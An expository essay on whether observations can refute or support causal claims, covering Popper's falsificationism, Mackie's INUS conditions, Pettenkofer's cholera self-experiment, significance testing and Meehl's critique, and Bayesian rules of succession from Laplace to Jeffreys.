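- For every x there is a y such that x + y and (2 + x) − y are both prime.
- For every x there is a y such that x + y and (2 + x) + y are both prime.

If x is 4 and y is 1, the first formula gives 5 and 5, which add up to 10. The second gives 5 and 7, two primes that differ by 2. The first statement is a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For any given x, only values of y up to x could work, because for larger y, (2 + x) − y is too small to be prime. We can therefore try them all, and if none works, the conjecture is false. The second statement is a version of the twin-prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Here y can be as large as you like,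 so trying values one by one can never show that none works.

The same difference matters for causal claims. No observation could refute "Every case of malaria has some cause", because the claim sets no limit on where to look for the cause. But a patient who fell ill after spending a month behind mosquito-proof gauze would contradict "Every case of malaria follows a mosquito bite within the past month". Similarly, if Popper had claimed only that every kind of thread has some breaking weight, a thread that held would not refute him, because its breaking weight could always be higher. His claim about S1 threads can be refuted because he gave a figure, 1 lb.

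### Observation reports can be wrong

If science can reach neither truth nor falsity, as Reichenbach held, then a refutation is also only probable. For example, when the S1 thread seems to hold 2 lbs, the weight may have been lighter, or the thread may have come from the wrong spool.

Popper accepted that no observation report is certain. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees at the time, because "glass" and "water" refer to things that behave in certain regular ways. McGinn used much the same point against him. If a bird is a swan, it has a certain anatomy and ancestry and will behave as swans do. McGinn argued that people have to rely on induction to accept that it is a swan. If Popper says instead that "this is a black swan" is just another conjecture, then people who reject the law that all swans are white are only preferring one conjecture to another.

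Popper replied that testing has to stop somewhere, although logic never requires it to stop at a particular point. Someone who doubts the 2-lb weight can put it on a scale, then test the scale, and so on. Investigators stop at easily tested reports that they agree to accept, and they can resume testing if anyone objects. He compared this to a jury, which reaches its verdict by following rules meant to uncover the truth. The verdict may still be wrong, and a court can overturn it. He also compared science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles when they seem firm enough, even though the piles have not reached solid ground.

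Popper went further and denied that experience justifies a report at all. He thought that seeing the thread hold may cause people to accept that it held, but doesn't justify the statement any more than thumping the table would. This is hard to accept, since people trust a jury's verdict largely because the jurors have heard the evidence. If seeing the thread hold gives nobody a reason to believe that it held, it also gives nobody a reason to reject the law. It is more plausible that observation supports reports without making them certain, and this view is compatible with the asymmetry.

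Uncertainty about observation reports makes a refutation less secure, but the asymmetry remains because it concerns what would follow if the reports were true. Popper points out that a finite set of true reports can refute a law, but that people could not deduce the law from those reports even if they were certain of every one.

Probability makes the difference more precise, in terms Reichenbach could accept. A law and a report that contradicts it cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If it is 99 per cent probable that an S1 thread held 2 lbs, then it is at most 1 per cent probable that all S1 threads break above 1 lb. But even certainty that a thousand S1 threads broke above 1 lb does not by itself set any minimum for the probability that all S1 threads do.

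### Does a refuting result have to be repeatable?

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper wrote that scientists should reject a theory only when they discover an effect that others can reproduce, not because of one odd report. They should describe the effect in a falsifying hypothesis, his term for a modest claim that contradicts the theory and has passed tests of its own. Against "all ravens are black", this hypothesis might be that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo. Against the law about S1 threads, it might be that threads from a certain spool hold 2 lbs.

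McGinn objected that a falsification itself needs support from induction. Suppose a theory predicts that two chemicals will react when mixed, and they don't. Chemists normally assume that the chemicals won't react next time either, which McGinn calls "plain and simple induction". If the chemicals did react in later trials, chemists would conclude that something had gone wrong in the first one.

But if the theory is that these chemicals always react under certain conditions, one real failure to react under those conditions makes it false, even if they react every time afterwards. Repeating the experiment helps chemists find out whether the first report was true, but it does not make the contradiction any stronger.

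When the biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often scientists must reproduce an effect, Popper answered that in some cases they need not do so even once. A visitor to the zoo who learns that the white ravens have died can still check the report of them by questioning witnesses and looking at documents. Michael Kennedy defends Popper in a similar way in a reader's comment on the blog post *Colin McGinn on Popper* (2013), describing repeated experiments as attempts to refute both the theory and the previous test.

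These replies answer only part of McGinn's objection. Nobody needs induction to get from "the chemicals did not react" to "they do not always react". But chemists who trust the first result because five repetitions agreed with it do seem to be using induction, since they infer from the later trials that the first was not a fluke. Popper could say that the report has survived five attempts to refute it. He would then have to explain why surviving tests is a reason to trust a report, and the same question arises for causal laws.

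One of Popper's favourite refutations shows how scientists make such decisions in practice. In J. J. Thomson's model, positive charge was spread throughout the atom. Ernest Rutherford accepted this model until his students Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired positively charged alpha particles at gold leaf. About one in 20,000 bounced back. A single rebound might have been a mistake, but the rebounds continued at a regular rate. Rutherford later said it was almost as if someone had fired a fifteen-inch shell at tissue paper and it had come back and hit them. Popper admits that these rebounds were not strictly impossible on Thomson's model, just as it is not logically impossible for tissue paper to turn back one shell in 20,000. Rutherford and Bohr rejected the model anyway, and Rutherford proposed that atoms have a nucleus.

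## Which observations would refute different kinds of causal claim

The law about threads and "all swans are white" are easy to refute because they allow no exceptions. Most causal claims allow exceptions. "C causes E" also has at least seven meanings, and an observation that contradicts one may be consistent with another.

| "C causes E" may mean | Logical form | What would refute it | What would establish it |
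|---|---|---|---|
| C always produces E | Universal: E follows every C | One C without E | No number of cases |
| E never occurs without C | Universal: every E has a C before it | One E without C | No number of cases |
| C is a component cause of E | Mixed: some further conditions always produce E together with C, but not without it | Nothing, unless the claim names the further conditions | Two cases alike except for C, with E only where C is present |
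| C can cause E | Existential: in some circumstances, C causes E | Nothing, however many Cs are harmless | One case in which C caused E |
| C raises the average rate of E | Statistical: in a given population, E is more frequent with C than it would be without C | Nothing strictly, but a chosen rule can reject it | Nothing strictly, but a chosen rule can reject the claim of no effect |
| This C caused this E | Singular, but it depends on general claims too | Showing that C, or something C needed, was missing | Tracing how E came about and excluding other causes |
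| Other things being equal, C causes E | Universal, with a condition | One C without E when other things were equal | No number of cases |

The last column gives what would establish each claim in practice, which is less than proof.

### "Always" and "never without"

A cause C is sufficient for an effect E if it always produces E, and necessary for E if E never occurs without it. Susser (2001), in *Causality in public health science*, points out that a cause may be both, only one, or neither, and suggests that neither is probably the most common case.

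To call a cause sufficient or necessary for an effect is to make a universal claim, so one counterexample can refute either claim, though each requires a different kind. The philosopher J. L. Mackie uses the example of yellow fever in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). The virus is necessary for the disease but not sufficient, because people who have recovered from yellow fever are immune. If one of them receives the virus and stays well, that refutes "the virus always produces yellow fever". Only a yellow-fever patient without the virus could refute "yellow fever never occurs without the virus".

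Mackie adds that this second claim is not true by definition, because people can identify the virus and the disease separately. If doctors diagnosed yellow fever only after finding the virus, no patient could count against the claim.

### Component causes

Suppose experts trace a house fire to a short circuit. Mackie observes that they do not think the short circuit was either necessary or sufficient for the fire. An overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire, and the short circuit would not have done so if there had been no flammable material nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the fire, although other sets could also have started one.

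Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his formal definition, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and some Y:

- "(A and X) or Y" is both necessary and sufficient for P, and
- neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself.

Here P is the fire and A is the short circuit. X is the inflammable material, the missing sprinkler and whatever else the short circuit needed to start the fire, and Y is all the other ways a fire could have started.

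Rothman and Greenland use a very similar model in epidemiology. Their component causes are the members of a sufficient cause, which is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease. Both models assume that some set of conditions guarantees the effect. If nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays, that assumption fails for decay, and causal claims about decay can only describe rates or probabilities.

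The important words in the definition are "for some X". Mackie's example is the claim that eating sweets causes dental decay. Someone who eats sweets all day and keeps perfect teeth does not refute the claim, because that person may lack one of the other factors in X, such as ordinary, non-resistant teeth. People know the contents of X "only roughly and incompletely", so Mackie calls such claims "gappy" laws.

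Filling the gap makes the claim refutable. "Sweets cause decay in anyone who has ordinary teeth and never brushes them" is a universal claim, so one person who fits the description but has no decay would refute it. It is also more likely to be false than the version with the gap, since whoever filled the gap may have left out a factor.

Evidence that something else caused E is not evidence that C didn't cause it. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. Assuming the differences are all causal, people who do both would have a rate of 3 if they didn't smoke, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases among them, or 75 per cent. If they didn't drink, their rate would be 4, so drinking accounts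 for 8 of every 12, or 67 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some cases needed both.

Rothman and Greenland report that scientists once wrongly assumed that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes must add up to 100 per cent. An unpublished paper from the 1970s attributed as much as 40 per cent of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that much less than 40 per cent was left after subtracting the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes. The figure may have been too high, but this argument could not refute it, because a case of cancer can have both smoking and asbestos among its causes.

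### Pettenkofer's experiment

On 7 October 1892 Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich professor in his seventies and a founder of scientific hygiene, swallowed a pure culture of cholera bacilli. He did this to argue against Robert Koch, the bacteriologist who had identified the bacillus in the 1880s. According to Mendelsohn, cholera had killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg in the previous two months, yet Pettenkofer suffered nothing worse than diarrhoea.

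Oppenheimer and Susser (2007) write in *The Context and Challenge of von Pettenkofer's Contributions to Epidemiology* that Pettenkofer was trying to falsify Koch's claim that the bacillus was the sufficient cause of cholera. If Koch's claim was that everyone who swallows the bacillus gets cholera, one person who swallowed it and stayed healthy would refute it, so Pettenkofer had chosen the right kind of test.

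Even this refutation depends on what counts as cholera. LMU Munich's profile of Pettenkofer, *The father of hygiene*, calls his diarrhoea "violent". Anyone who counts diarrhoea caused by the bacillus as mild cholera can say that he did get the disease. Paget (1904), in *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals*, quotes a medical work of 1900 that came close to this view, citing self-experiments in Munich and Paris as evidence that the bacillus can produce "cholera-like infections". Doctors were justified in using such experiments to support the claim that the bacillus can cause disease, and Pettenkofer was justified in using his own to attack the claim that it always does.

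Pettenkofer's experiment could not refute the claim that cholera never occurs without the bacillus. For that, he would have needed a cholera patient without the bacillus, and he did not claim to have one. In a lecture that November, he accepted that cholera patients constantly had the bacillus in their excreta, and that it therefore "had something to do with the process". He doubted only that it was the cause "alone". Burnett's *The X Factor* reprints part of the lecture from a report in the British Medical Journal.

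It is less clear which of these claims Koch was making. The historical essay *Common sense proper training and sound reasoning* (2008) attributes several unstated assumptions to Koch's tradition. One is that researchers should describe causes as necessary, while assuming that these causes are also sufficient to explain the disease. If that is right, Pettenkofer challenged the assumption that the bacillus was sufficient, but did not refute the claim that it was necessary, for which Koch's followers had the best evidence. "The bacillus is the sole cause of cholera" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that cholera never occurs without the bacillus, or that the bacillus can cause cholera without any other factor.

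*Koch's Postulates* (Ross and Woodward, 2016) defends Koch's reasoning by interpreting it in terms of interventions. On Woodward's account, roughly, C causes E if changing C would change E in at least some circumstances. One man who drank the bacillus and stayed fairly well therefore does not refute the claim that it causes the disease, since his circumstances may not have been ones in which drinking it makes people ill.

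Pettenkofer's own theory was that cholera needed three factors. In Burnett's summary, x was the germ, y was some condition of the locality and z was the susceptibility of the individual. This is a claim about component causes, and it fits both the healthy drinker and the Hamburg epidemic. But Pettenkofer could say little about y except that the nature and moisture of the soil had an important influence. If people in some town swallowed the bacillus and stayed well, he could say that y was missing there, and if they fell ill, that it was present. His theory was closer to the truth than "the germ always produces cholera", but y was so vague that the theory was much harder to refute.

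Pettenkofer's view was also the less useful guide in 1892. Oppenheimer and Susser relate that the German government sent Koch to Hamburg, where he contained the cholera epidemic with quarantine, disinfection and boiled water, measures that Pettenkofer regularly rejected. These measures could work even if the bacillus was not sufficient to cause cholera, because removing any one component of a sufficient cause prevents the cases that depend on that component.

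### When the denial is easier to refute

Rothman and Greenland note that transfusions can cause HIV infection, but only if the blood contains the virus, and that tampons can cause toxic shock syndrome but rarely do. The first claim is existential, meaning it requires only that some transfusion, in some circumstances, causes an infection. A million harmless transfusions therefore do not contradict it.

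The denial, "transfusions never cause HIV infection", is universal, so a single infection from a transfusion would refute it. One case can therefore establish that C can cause E, but no observation can refute that claim, which reverses the usual asymmetry between proof and refutation. In Manson's experiment, his son's fever refuted "mosquitoes never carry malaria", but no number of healthy volunteers could have refuted "mosquitoes can carry malaria".

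Claims about component causes work the same way as long as they leave X unspecified. Much of medicine consists of such claims, so the thesis applies most clearly to claims that C always produces E, which doctors seldom make.

However, "transfusions never cause HIV infection" is harder to refute than "all ravens are black". A bystander can report a white raven, or that a patient had a transfusion and later tested positive, but not that the transfusion was responsible, because the patient might have caught the virus in some other way. Refuting the claim about transfusions therefore requires accepting a singular causal claim, which takes further assumptions. Those assumptions were easy to accept in Manson's case because London had no malaria.

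Some apparent counterexamples to "C can cause E" are irrelevant to it. If an infection came before a transfusion, the transfusion did not cause it. But as Rothman and Greenland point out, such a case is no evidence for or against the claim that transfusions can cause later infections.

Adding a figure makes the claim testable, as with the breaking weight of threads. If one transfusion in a thousand caused an infection, the probability of a run of 3,000 transfusions without any would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. A hospital with such a record could not conclude that transfusions never cause infection, but it would have good reason to reject a rate as high as one in a thousand.

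### Claims about a single case

A singular causal claim may be easier to refute than the general claim behind it. Mackie suggests that someone who says "the short circuit caused this fire" often implies four things:

1. A short circuit is at least an INUS condition of such a fire.
2. There was a short circuit on this occasion.
3. The other conditions it needed were present too.
4. No other sufficient condition, such as an overturned stove in the straw, was present.

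Disproving any of these would usually rebut the claim. The first is general and hard to refute, but the others concern one house on one night. Evidence that the power company had cut off the electricity an hour before the fire would refute "a short circuit caused this fire" but not "short circuits can cause fires."

A singular claim can be true even if the effect would have happened anyway. In an example that Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their gang would have sent others to do it. Smith and Jones still clearly caused the crime, because the substitutes never acted. Mackie also discusses two bullets that pass through a man's heart at the same moment, each sufficient to kill him. He thinks that people do not know which bullet to call the cause. No observation would settle this, since the uncertainty is about the word "cause".

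To establish a singular claim, investigators often compare the situation before and after a change. Mackie's example is a piece of blue litmus paper that turns red when someone dips it in a liquid. Assume that some condition is both necessary and sufficient for the paper's turning red, and that it consists of factors on a known list. Assume also that dipping was the only factor on the list that changed. Then:

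1. Before the dipping the paper was not red, so no sufficient condition for redness was present.
2. Any sufficient condition that did not involve dipping would consist of factors that had not changed, so it was still absent afterwards.
3. Afterwards the paper was red, so some sufficient condition was present.
4. So that condition involved the dipping.

This argument is valid. Mackie concludes that an observation can reveal "not merely a sequence but a causal sequence", which seems to contradict Hume, but the observation alone is only of dry blue paper followed by wet red paper. The causal conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the change had a cause and that the list includes it, and experience can prove neither. Given those assumptions, a single experiment establishes that this dipping turned this paper red and that dipping in such a liquid can turn litmus paper red.

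### "Other things being equal"

People often protect a causal claim with the phrase "other things being equal". For example, an economist may hold that restricting credit causes unemployment, other things being equal. If a country restricts credit and unemployment falls, the economist can reply that an export boom interfered. This may be true, but if the economist treats every failed prediction as proof that something interfered, no observation could refute the claim.

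The possible interferences may be endless, in which case we can't avoid the problem by listing them all in advance. Mackie quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven, who wrote that accidental interference is "almost inexhaustibly possible" and hard to exclude by specific qualifications without making the claim true by definition. For example, even a short circuit surrounded by dry straw will not burn the house down if a nuclear explosion destroys the earth a moment later.

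Mackie's solution is to state causal claims relative to a "causal field", the range of cases the claim is about. The economist's field might be economies with a large private sector and free wage earners. A centrally planned economy with full employment would then be irrelevant. Similarly, if the question is what causes influenza in humans, it does not matter that a proposed cause fails to produce influenza in rats. The nuclear explosion also falls outside the field.

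This works well for remote possibilities and for cases nobody had in mind. It does not help with the export boom, because the kind of economy the economist meant does have export booms. The economist must either leave the absence of a boom among the unnamed conditions in X or name it. Leaving it unnamed means defending only a gappy law. Naming it risks refutation by a country that restricted credit, had no boom and kept its jobs. Mackie admits that people often take the field for granted or indicate it only roughly. Someone who can change the field after seeing the result can save any claim, so critics should ask for the field to be fixed before the test.

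### Rejecting a statistical claim by a rule

"C raises the average rate of E" is a claim about a population, so it can be true in one and false in another. Rothman and Greenland repeat an example about a strain of fowl that gets yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who owns only this strain, and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, finds that the type of corn greatly affects leg color. It would have no effect on a farm without this strain. The biology is the same on both farms, but the second has no birds with the necessary genes.

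Even for one fixed population, no result strictly contradicts a claim about rates. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper accepted that statements of probability are not strictly falsifiable. He argued that scientists can still treat them as falsifiable if they adopt a methodological rule of disregarding extremely improbable outcomes.

Researchers routinely decide before a trial to reject a claim if the result would be very improbable were the claim true. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, notes that biologists and social scientists have widely adopted 5 per cent or 1 per cent as the limit. With a 5 per cent limit, researchers will wrongly reject a true claim about one time in twenty. With a 1 per cent limit, they will make this mistake less often but fail to reject more false claims,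 and logic does not determine which limit is right.

In an invented trial, 1,000 people take a drug and 1,000 similar people do not. Of the treated people, 95 die (9.5 per cent), and of the untreated people, 98 die (9.8 per cent), a difference of 0.3 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much this difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the trial. For two groups it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is each group's death rate and n is its size. Here that is the square root of (0.098 × 0.902)/1,000 + (0.095 × 0.905)/1,000, which is about 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. A 5 per cent rule roughly means rejecting any claim that predicts a difference more than two standard errors from the one observed. Here that means rejecting claims that the drug lowers the death rate by more than about 2.9 points, or raises it by more than about 2.3.

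- "The drug halves deaths" predicts a fall of about 4.9 points. The observed fall is 4.6 points short of this, or about three and a half standard errors, so the rule rejects the claim.
- "The drug has no effect" predicts no difference. The result is only about a quarter of a standard error away, so the rule does not reject the claim.
- "The drug prevents some deaths" does not predict any particular difference. It would be true if the drug lowered the rate by 1 point, which fits the result well, so the rule does not reject this claim either.

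For the same reason, the trial also fails to reject the claim "The drug causes some deaths". Failing to reject a claim is therefore very weak support for it, since the same trial fails to reject its rivals.

A clearly higher death rate among treated people could reject the claim that the drug lowers the average death rate. For example, if 130 treated people had died, the rate would have been 3.2 percentage points higher with the drug, which is more than two standard errors. But this would not refute "the drug prevents some deaths" if that is a claim about individuals, because the drug could have saved ten people and killed forty-two others.

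Suppose a second trial has 100,000 people in each group and finds the same death rates. The standard error is about 0.13 points, so the difference of 0.3 points is more than two standard errors from zero, and the rule rejects "no effect". Researchers would call this result "statistically significant" and the earlier one not. The two trials found the same effect and differ only in the number of people studied, so Rothman and Greenland call it "completely fallacious" to describe such studies as inconsistent, as people sometimes do.

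### Why researchers test the claim of no effect

"Smoking causes cardiovascular disease" does not specify how much disease smoking causes, or in whom, so it is hard to find a result that would contradict it. Rothman and Greenland explain that epidemiologists usually deal with this vagueness by testing the null hypothesis that smoking has no effect. The null hypothesis predicts that smokers and comparable non-smokers will have the same rate of disease, so any association can count against it, as long as the study is free of bias.

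Testing the null hypothesis is a practical use of the reversed asymmetry. Researchers who believe a vague causal claim try to refute its precise denial. If they succeed, they have reason to think there is some effect, but they have learned little about how it comes about.

The condition about bias matters. Rothman and Greenland describe studies that found much more cancer of the womb lining among women who took oestrogen. Horwitz and Feinstein proposed that oestrogen did not cause the extra cancers but caused bleeding, which sent women to the doctor, who then found cancers that would otherwise have been found later. This explanation predicted the highest risk among women who had only just started treatment, since the bleeding tends to begin soon after. The association was the same for short-term and long-term users, so epidemiologists rejected the explanation for all but a small fraction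 of the cases. The causal theory predicted that risk would tend to rise with longer use, which does not fit an equal association very well either, but this prediction is too vague for the result to refute it.

Meehl argued that rejecting a null hypothesis is a very weak test of a researcher's theory. In psychology, he said, the null hypothesis is almost always false, whatever the theory, because two groups of people who differ in one respect will differ at least slightly in nearly every other. For example, he expected children's speed at naming colours to vary with their father's religion, because religion is related to social class, and class to vocabulary. He and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota school pupils, covering 45 assorted variables such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking. Of all the possible pairs of variables, 91 per cent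 had a statistically significant association.

If there is always some difference, a theory that predicts only its direction has a good chance of being right by luck. Meehl imagined drawing psychological theories from one urn and experiments from another, and pairing them at random. The theories would be unrelated to the experiments but would still predict the right direction half the time. A small or careless study might miss many of these differences, but a perfect one would detect them all, so a worthless theory's chance of success approaches one half as studies improve. Meehl compared this to a weather theory that "successfully predicted" rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

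Meehl argued that better measurement has the opposite effect in physics. A physical theory typically predicts a number, and more precise measurements narrow the range of results consistent with that number, so a false theory is more likely to fail. Meehl (1990) contrasted two uses of the same statistical test. A significant result counts against a strong theory, because it means that the observed value differs from the predicted one, but it counts in favour of a weak theory, which predicted only that there would be a difference.

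The drug trial shows both patterns. With 100,000 people in each group, "the drug halves deaths" could survive only if the observed fall in the death rate was within about 0.3 percentage points of the predicted fall, so success would be impressive. "The drug lowers the death rate" would pass with any fall above about 0.3 points. If every drug has some slight effect on mortality, about half of all drugs lower it, and a large enough trial would confirm the claim for nearly all of these.

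How widely the complaint applies outside psychology depends on whether null hypotheses in other fields are also nearly always false. Meehl conceded that his argument was less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, since the groups then differ only by chance and by the treatment, but he still thought that almost any treatment would slightly affect behaviour. It is plausible that hunger slightly affects how people name colours, but two identical sugar pills from different bottles presumably have exactly the same effect. When smokers get a disease many times as often as non-smokers, the size of the difference is also evidence, which a prediction of direction alone leaves out.

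A prediction that a drug reduces deaths by exactly 50 per cent is very unlikely to be true, and a large enough trial would reject it even if the true figure were 49. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answer Meehl with the "good-enough principle", which says that researchers should decide in advance how close to the prediction a result must be for the theory to pass. A claim that the drug reduces deaths by between 45 and 55 per cent could well be true, and a large trial could still reject it.

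## Whether evidence can support a causal claim without proving it

Most researchers would say that a claim gains support when it passes a demanding test, even though no test can prove it. Popper denied that the claim gains support in the sense of becoming more probable. The dispute depends on a theorem that Thomas Bayes, an English minister, seems to have found in the late 1740s. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) suggests that Bayes may have been answering Hume's *Enquiry*.

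### Bayes' theorem

Let P(H) be the probability of a claim H before some evidence E comes in, and let P(H | E) be its probability given that evidence. Bayes' theorem relates the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Another version is often easier to use. It gives the odds on H, which are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

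If a causal claim H rules out an observation E, then P(E | H) is zero, so observing E reduces the probability of H to zero, however high it was before. If H implies E, then P(E | H) is 1, and observing E multiplies the odds on H by 1 / P(E | not H), which is finite unless E was impossible without H. A long run of successful predictions can therefore bring H very close to certainty without proving it.

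The zero probability is only as secure as the report of E and the auxiliary assumptions behind the prediction. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, treats refutation as the extreme case of a process that is usually gradual. Evidence that is improbable but not impossible under a claim lowers the claim's probability by less than a refutation would. This account suits claims about rates, which no result strictly contradicts.

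The swamp test shows that a successful prediction can add only a little support to a causal claim. Suppose someone gives the gas theory a probability of 0.4, the mosquito theory 0.4, and all other explanations a combined 0.2. Malaria then falls where people drain the swamps. Both theories implied that it would, and suppose the other explanations made it 25 per cent likely. The probability of the fall was 0.4 + 0.4 + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.85, so the probability of the gas theory rises to 0.4 / 0.85, or about 0.47. The probability of the mosquito theory rises by the same amount, even though the mosquito theory is true and the gas theory is false.

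The mosquito-proof hut was a better test. Suppose people behind its gauze have a 1 in 10 chance of staying well if the gas theory is true, and a 9 in 10 chance if the mosquito theory is true. If the two theories were equally probable beforehand, the mosquito theory becomes nine times as probable as the gas theory when those people stay well.

Bayes' theorem does not supply the starting probabilities, such as the 0.4 for each theory. Much of the debate over probability and induction is about where they should come from.

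### The next case and the general law

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from ignorance. Suppose a treatment has the same unknown chance *p* of curing each patient, and every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The probability that the first *n* patients all recover is the average of *p*ⁿ over all these values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + 1 patients it is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that the next patient recovers, given that the first *n* did:

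(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sun, which he took to have risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. He concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again the next day. Many people have ridiculed him for this, but as Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, he added that the number would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons.

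The rule gives a very different answer for a general law. In *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (1918), the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined a bag of *N* counters, with every possible number of white ones equally probable. Someone draws *n* counters without putting any back, and all are white. Broad found that the next counter is white with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same as in Laplace's rule. The probability that all *N* counters are white is the probability that the next is white, times the probability that the one after it is white too, and so on to the end of the bag:

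(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

If someone has drawn 1,000 white counters from a bag of 1,000,000, the next is white with probability 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. But the probability that all the counters are white is the product of such fractions for every remaining draw. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.001.

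These numbers are compatible, because a bag with a few black counters would very probably have produced the same draws. The rule gives reasonable confidence about the next few cases, but less about longer runs. After 1,000 successes, the chance that the next 1,001 cases all succeed is only one half.

Augustus De Morgan noticed this before Broad. He remarked in 1847 that after 100 favourable cases, with 1,000 still to examine, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being favourable. But Zabell reports that Broad's readers saw the result as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

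Broad argued that the problem is even worse for laws of nature, because nobody draws from nature at random. Nobody can observe future crows, and most people see crows in only a small part of the world. It is like drawing from a bag with a partition that the hand can't get past. Europeans who had seen only white swans had this problem.

Broad still thought that inductive conclusions should be statements of probability, such as "it is highly probable, given these observations, that all crows are black". A white crow would disprove the claim that all crows are black, but the probability statement could still be true, because it depends only on the earlier observations. Broad concluded in *The Relation between Induction and Probability* (1920) that the laws of probability could not justify a strong belief in any law without some further proposition about nature.

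### Whether general laws have probability zero

As *N* grows without limit, Broad's fraction shrinks to zero. Popper concluded in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that every universal law has probability zero in an infinite universe. No evidence can then raise that probability, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability by a factor set by the evidence, and any multiple of zero is zero.

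Popper also gave an argument that does not depend on Laplace's assumption. "This treatment cures everyone" implies that it cures the first patient, the second, and so on. Suppose each of these statements has a probability below 1 and they are independent, so the truth of one does not change the probability of another. The probability that all are true is then the product of their probabilities. Even if each has a probability of 0.999, the probability that 10,000 are all true is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For an unlimited number of patients, it is zero.

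Popper's argument depends mainly on the assumption that the cases are independent. If they are, a thousand recoveries do not make the next one any more probable, so he has already excluded the kind of learning that his opponents believe in. He defended the assumption by arguing that any other would amount to postulating something like a causal connection between the cases, which logic alone cannot justify. That is true, but logic alone does not require anyone to treat the cases as independent either.

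Popper did not think a probability of zero counted against a law. He argued that scientists do not aim at high probability, because they want informative claims, and a claim can never be more probable than another claim it implies. "Mosquitoes carry malaria", for example, cannot be more probable than "some insect carries malaria". But an informative claim that starts with a low probability above zero can still become very probable as evidence comes in.

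Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, blamed the starting probabilities, complaining that Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Spreading probability evenly over all values of *p* leaves none for the exact value *p* = 1, so it rules out a law without exceptions before any evidence is considered. Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had argued in 1921 that such a law should start with some probability of its own. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was apparently the first to turn this idea into a specific alternative to Laplace's rule, in 1932, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023).

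Suppose the law starts with a probability of 1/2, and the other half is spread evenly over all values of *p*. If the law is true, *n* successes in a row are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(*n* + 1), as in Laplace's calculation. So *n* successes multiply the odds on the law by *n* + 1, and its probability rises from 1/2 to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 successes, the law's probability is about 0.999, and the chance that the next case is an exception is about 1 in 1,000,000. Under Laplace's assumption, the law's probability would still be zero, and the chance of an exception would be about 1 in 1,000. One real exception still reduces the probability of the law to zero.

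Costa accepts the arithmetic but objects that nothing in the data justifies starting at 1/2. But the exact starting figure matters less as evidence grows. If the law starts with odds of one in a million, 1,000 successes raise them only to about 1 in 1,000, but a billion successes raise them to about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. In the long run, the starting probability matters only if it is zero, and ignorance seems a poor reason to rule a law out completely.

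Jeffreys also allowed for the opposite law, that no member of a class has a given property. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains that he suggested setting aside some probability for this extreme and some for the other, that every member has it. Wagenmakers and colleagues find a similar idea in the Greek physician Galen, who wrote in the second century that a result seen once might occur always, generally, half the time or rarely, and only further trials can show which.

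Many causal claims allow exceptions, so they do not need a special starting probability. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes replacing a strict law with a "soft" one that allows a small proportion of failures. On Laplace's assumption, the probability that *p* is greater than 0.99 after *n* successes is 1 − 0.99^(*n* + 1), which is about 0.99996 after 1,000 successes. It is then almost certain that a treatment works more than 99 per cent of the time, even though the probability that it always works is still zero. The dispute over zero probability therefore matters much less for most of medicine than for laws that allow no exceptions.

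Martin and colleagues try to avoid using any starting probabilities. They score each value of *p* between 0 and 1 by how often, if *p* had that value, the results would fit it no better than the actual results do. A claim that covers several values of *p* gets the highest of their scores, whereas ordinary probabilities would be added. The claim's support is 1 minus the highest score of any value that would make it false.

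Suppose ten trials produce ten successes. The law *p* = 1 gets the maximum score of 1, but so does *p* = 0.97. A claim's support is 1 minus the highest score among the values it excludes, so the law has no support. No value up to 0.9 scores above about 0.42, so the claim that *p* is greater than 0.9 has support of about 0.58. The strict law remains possible until a trial fails, but successes never support it, which is close to Popper's view. However, the method assumes that *p* stays the same from one trial to the next, and Hume asked what justifies that kind of assumption.

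### Why favourable cases do not choose between rivals

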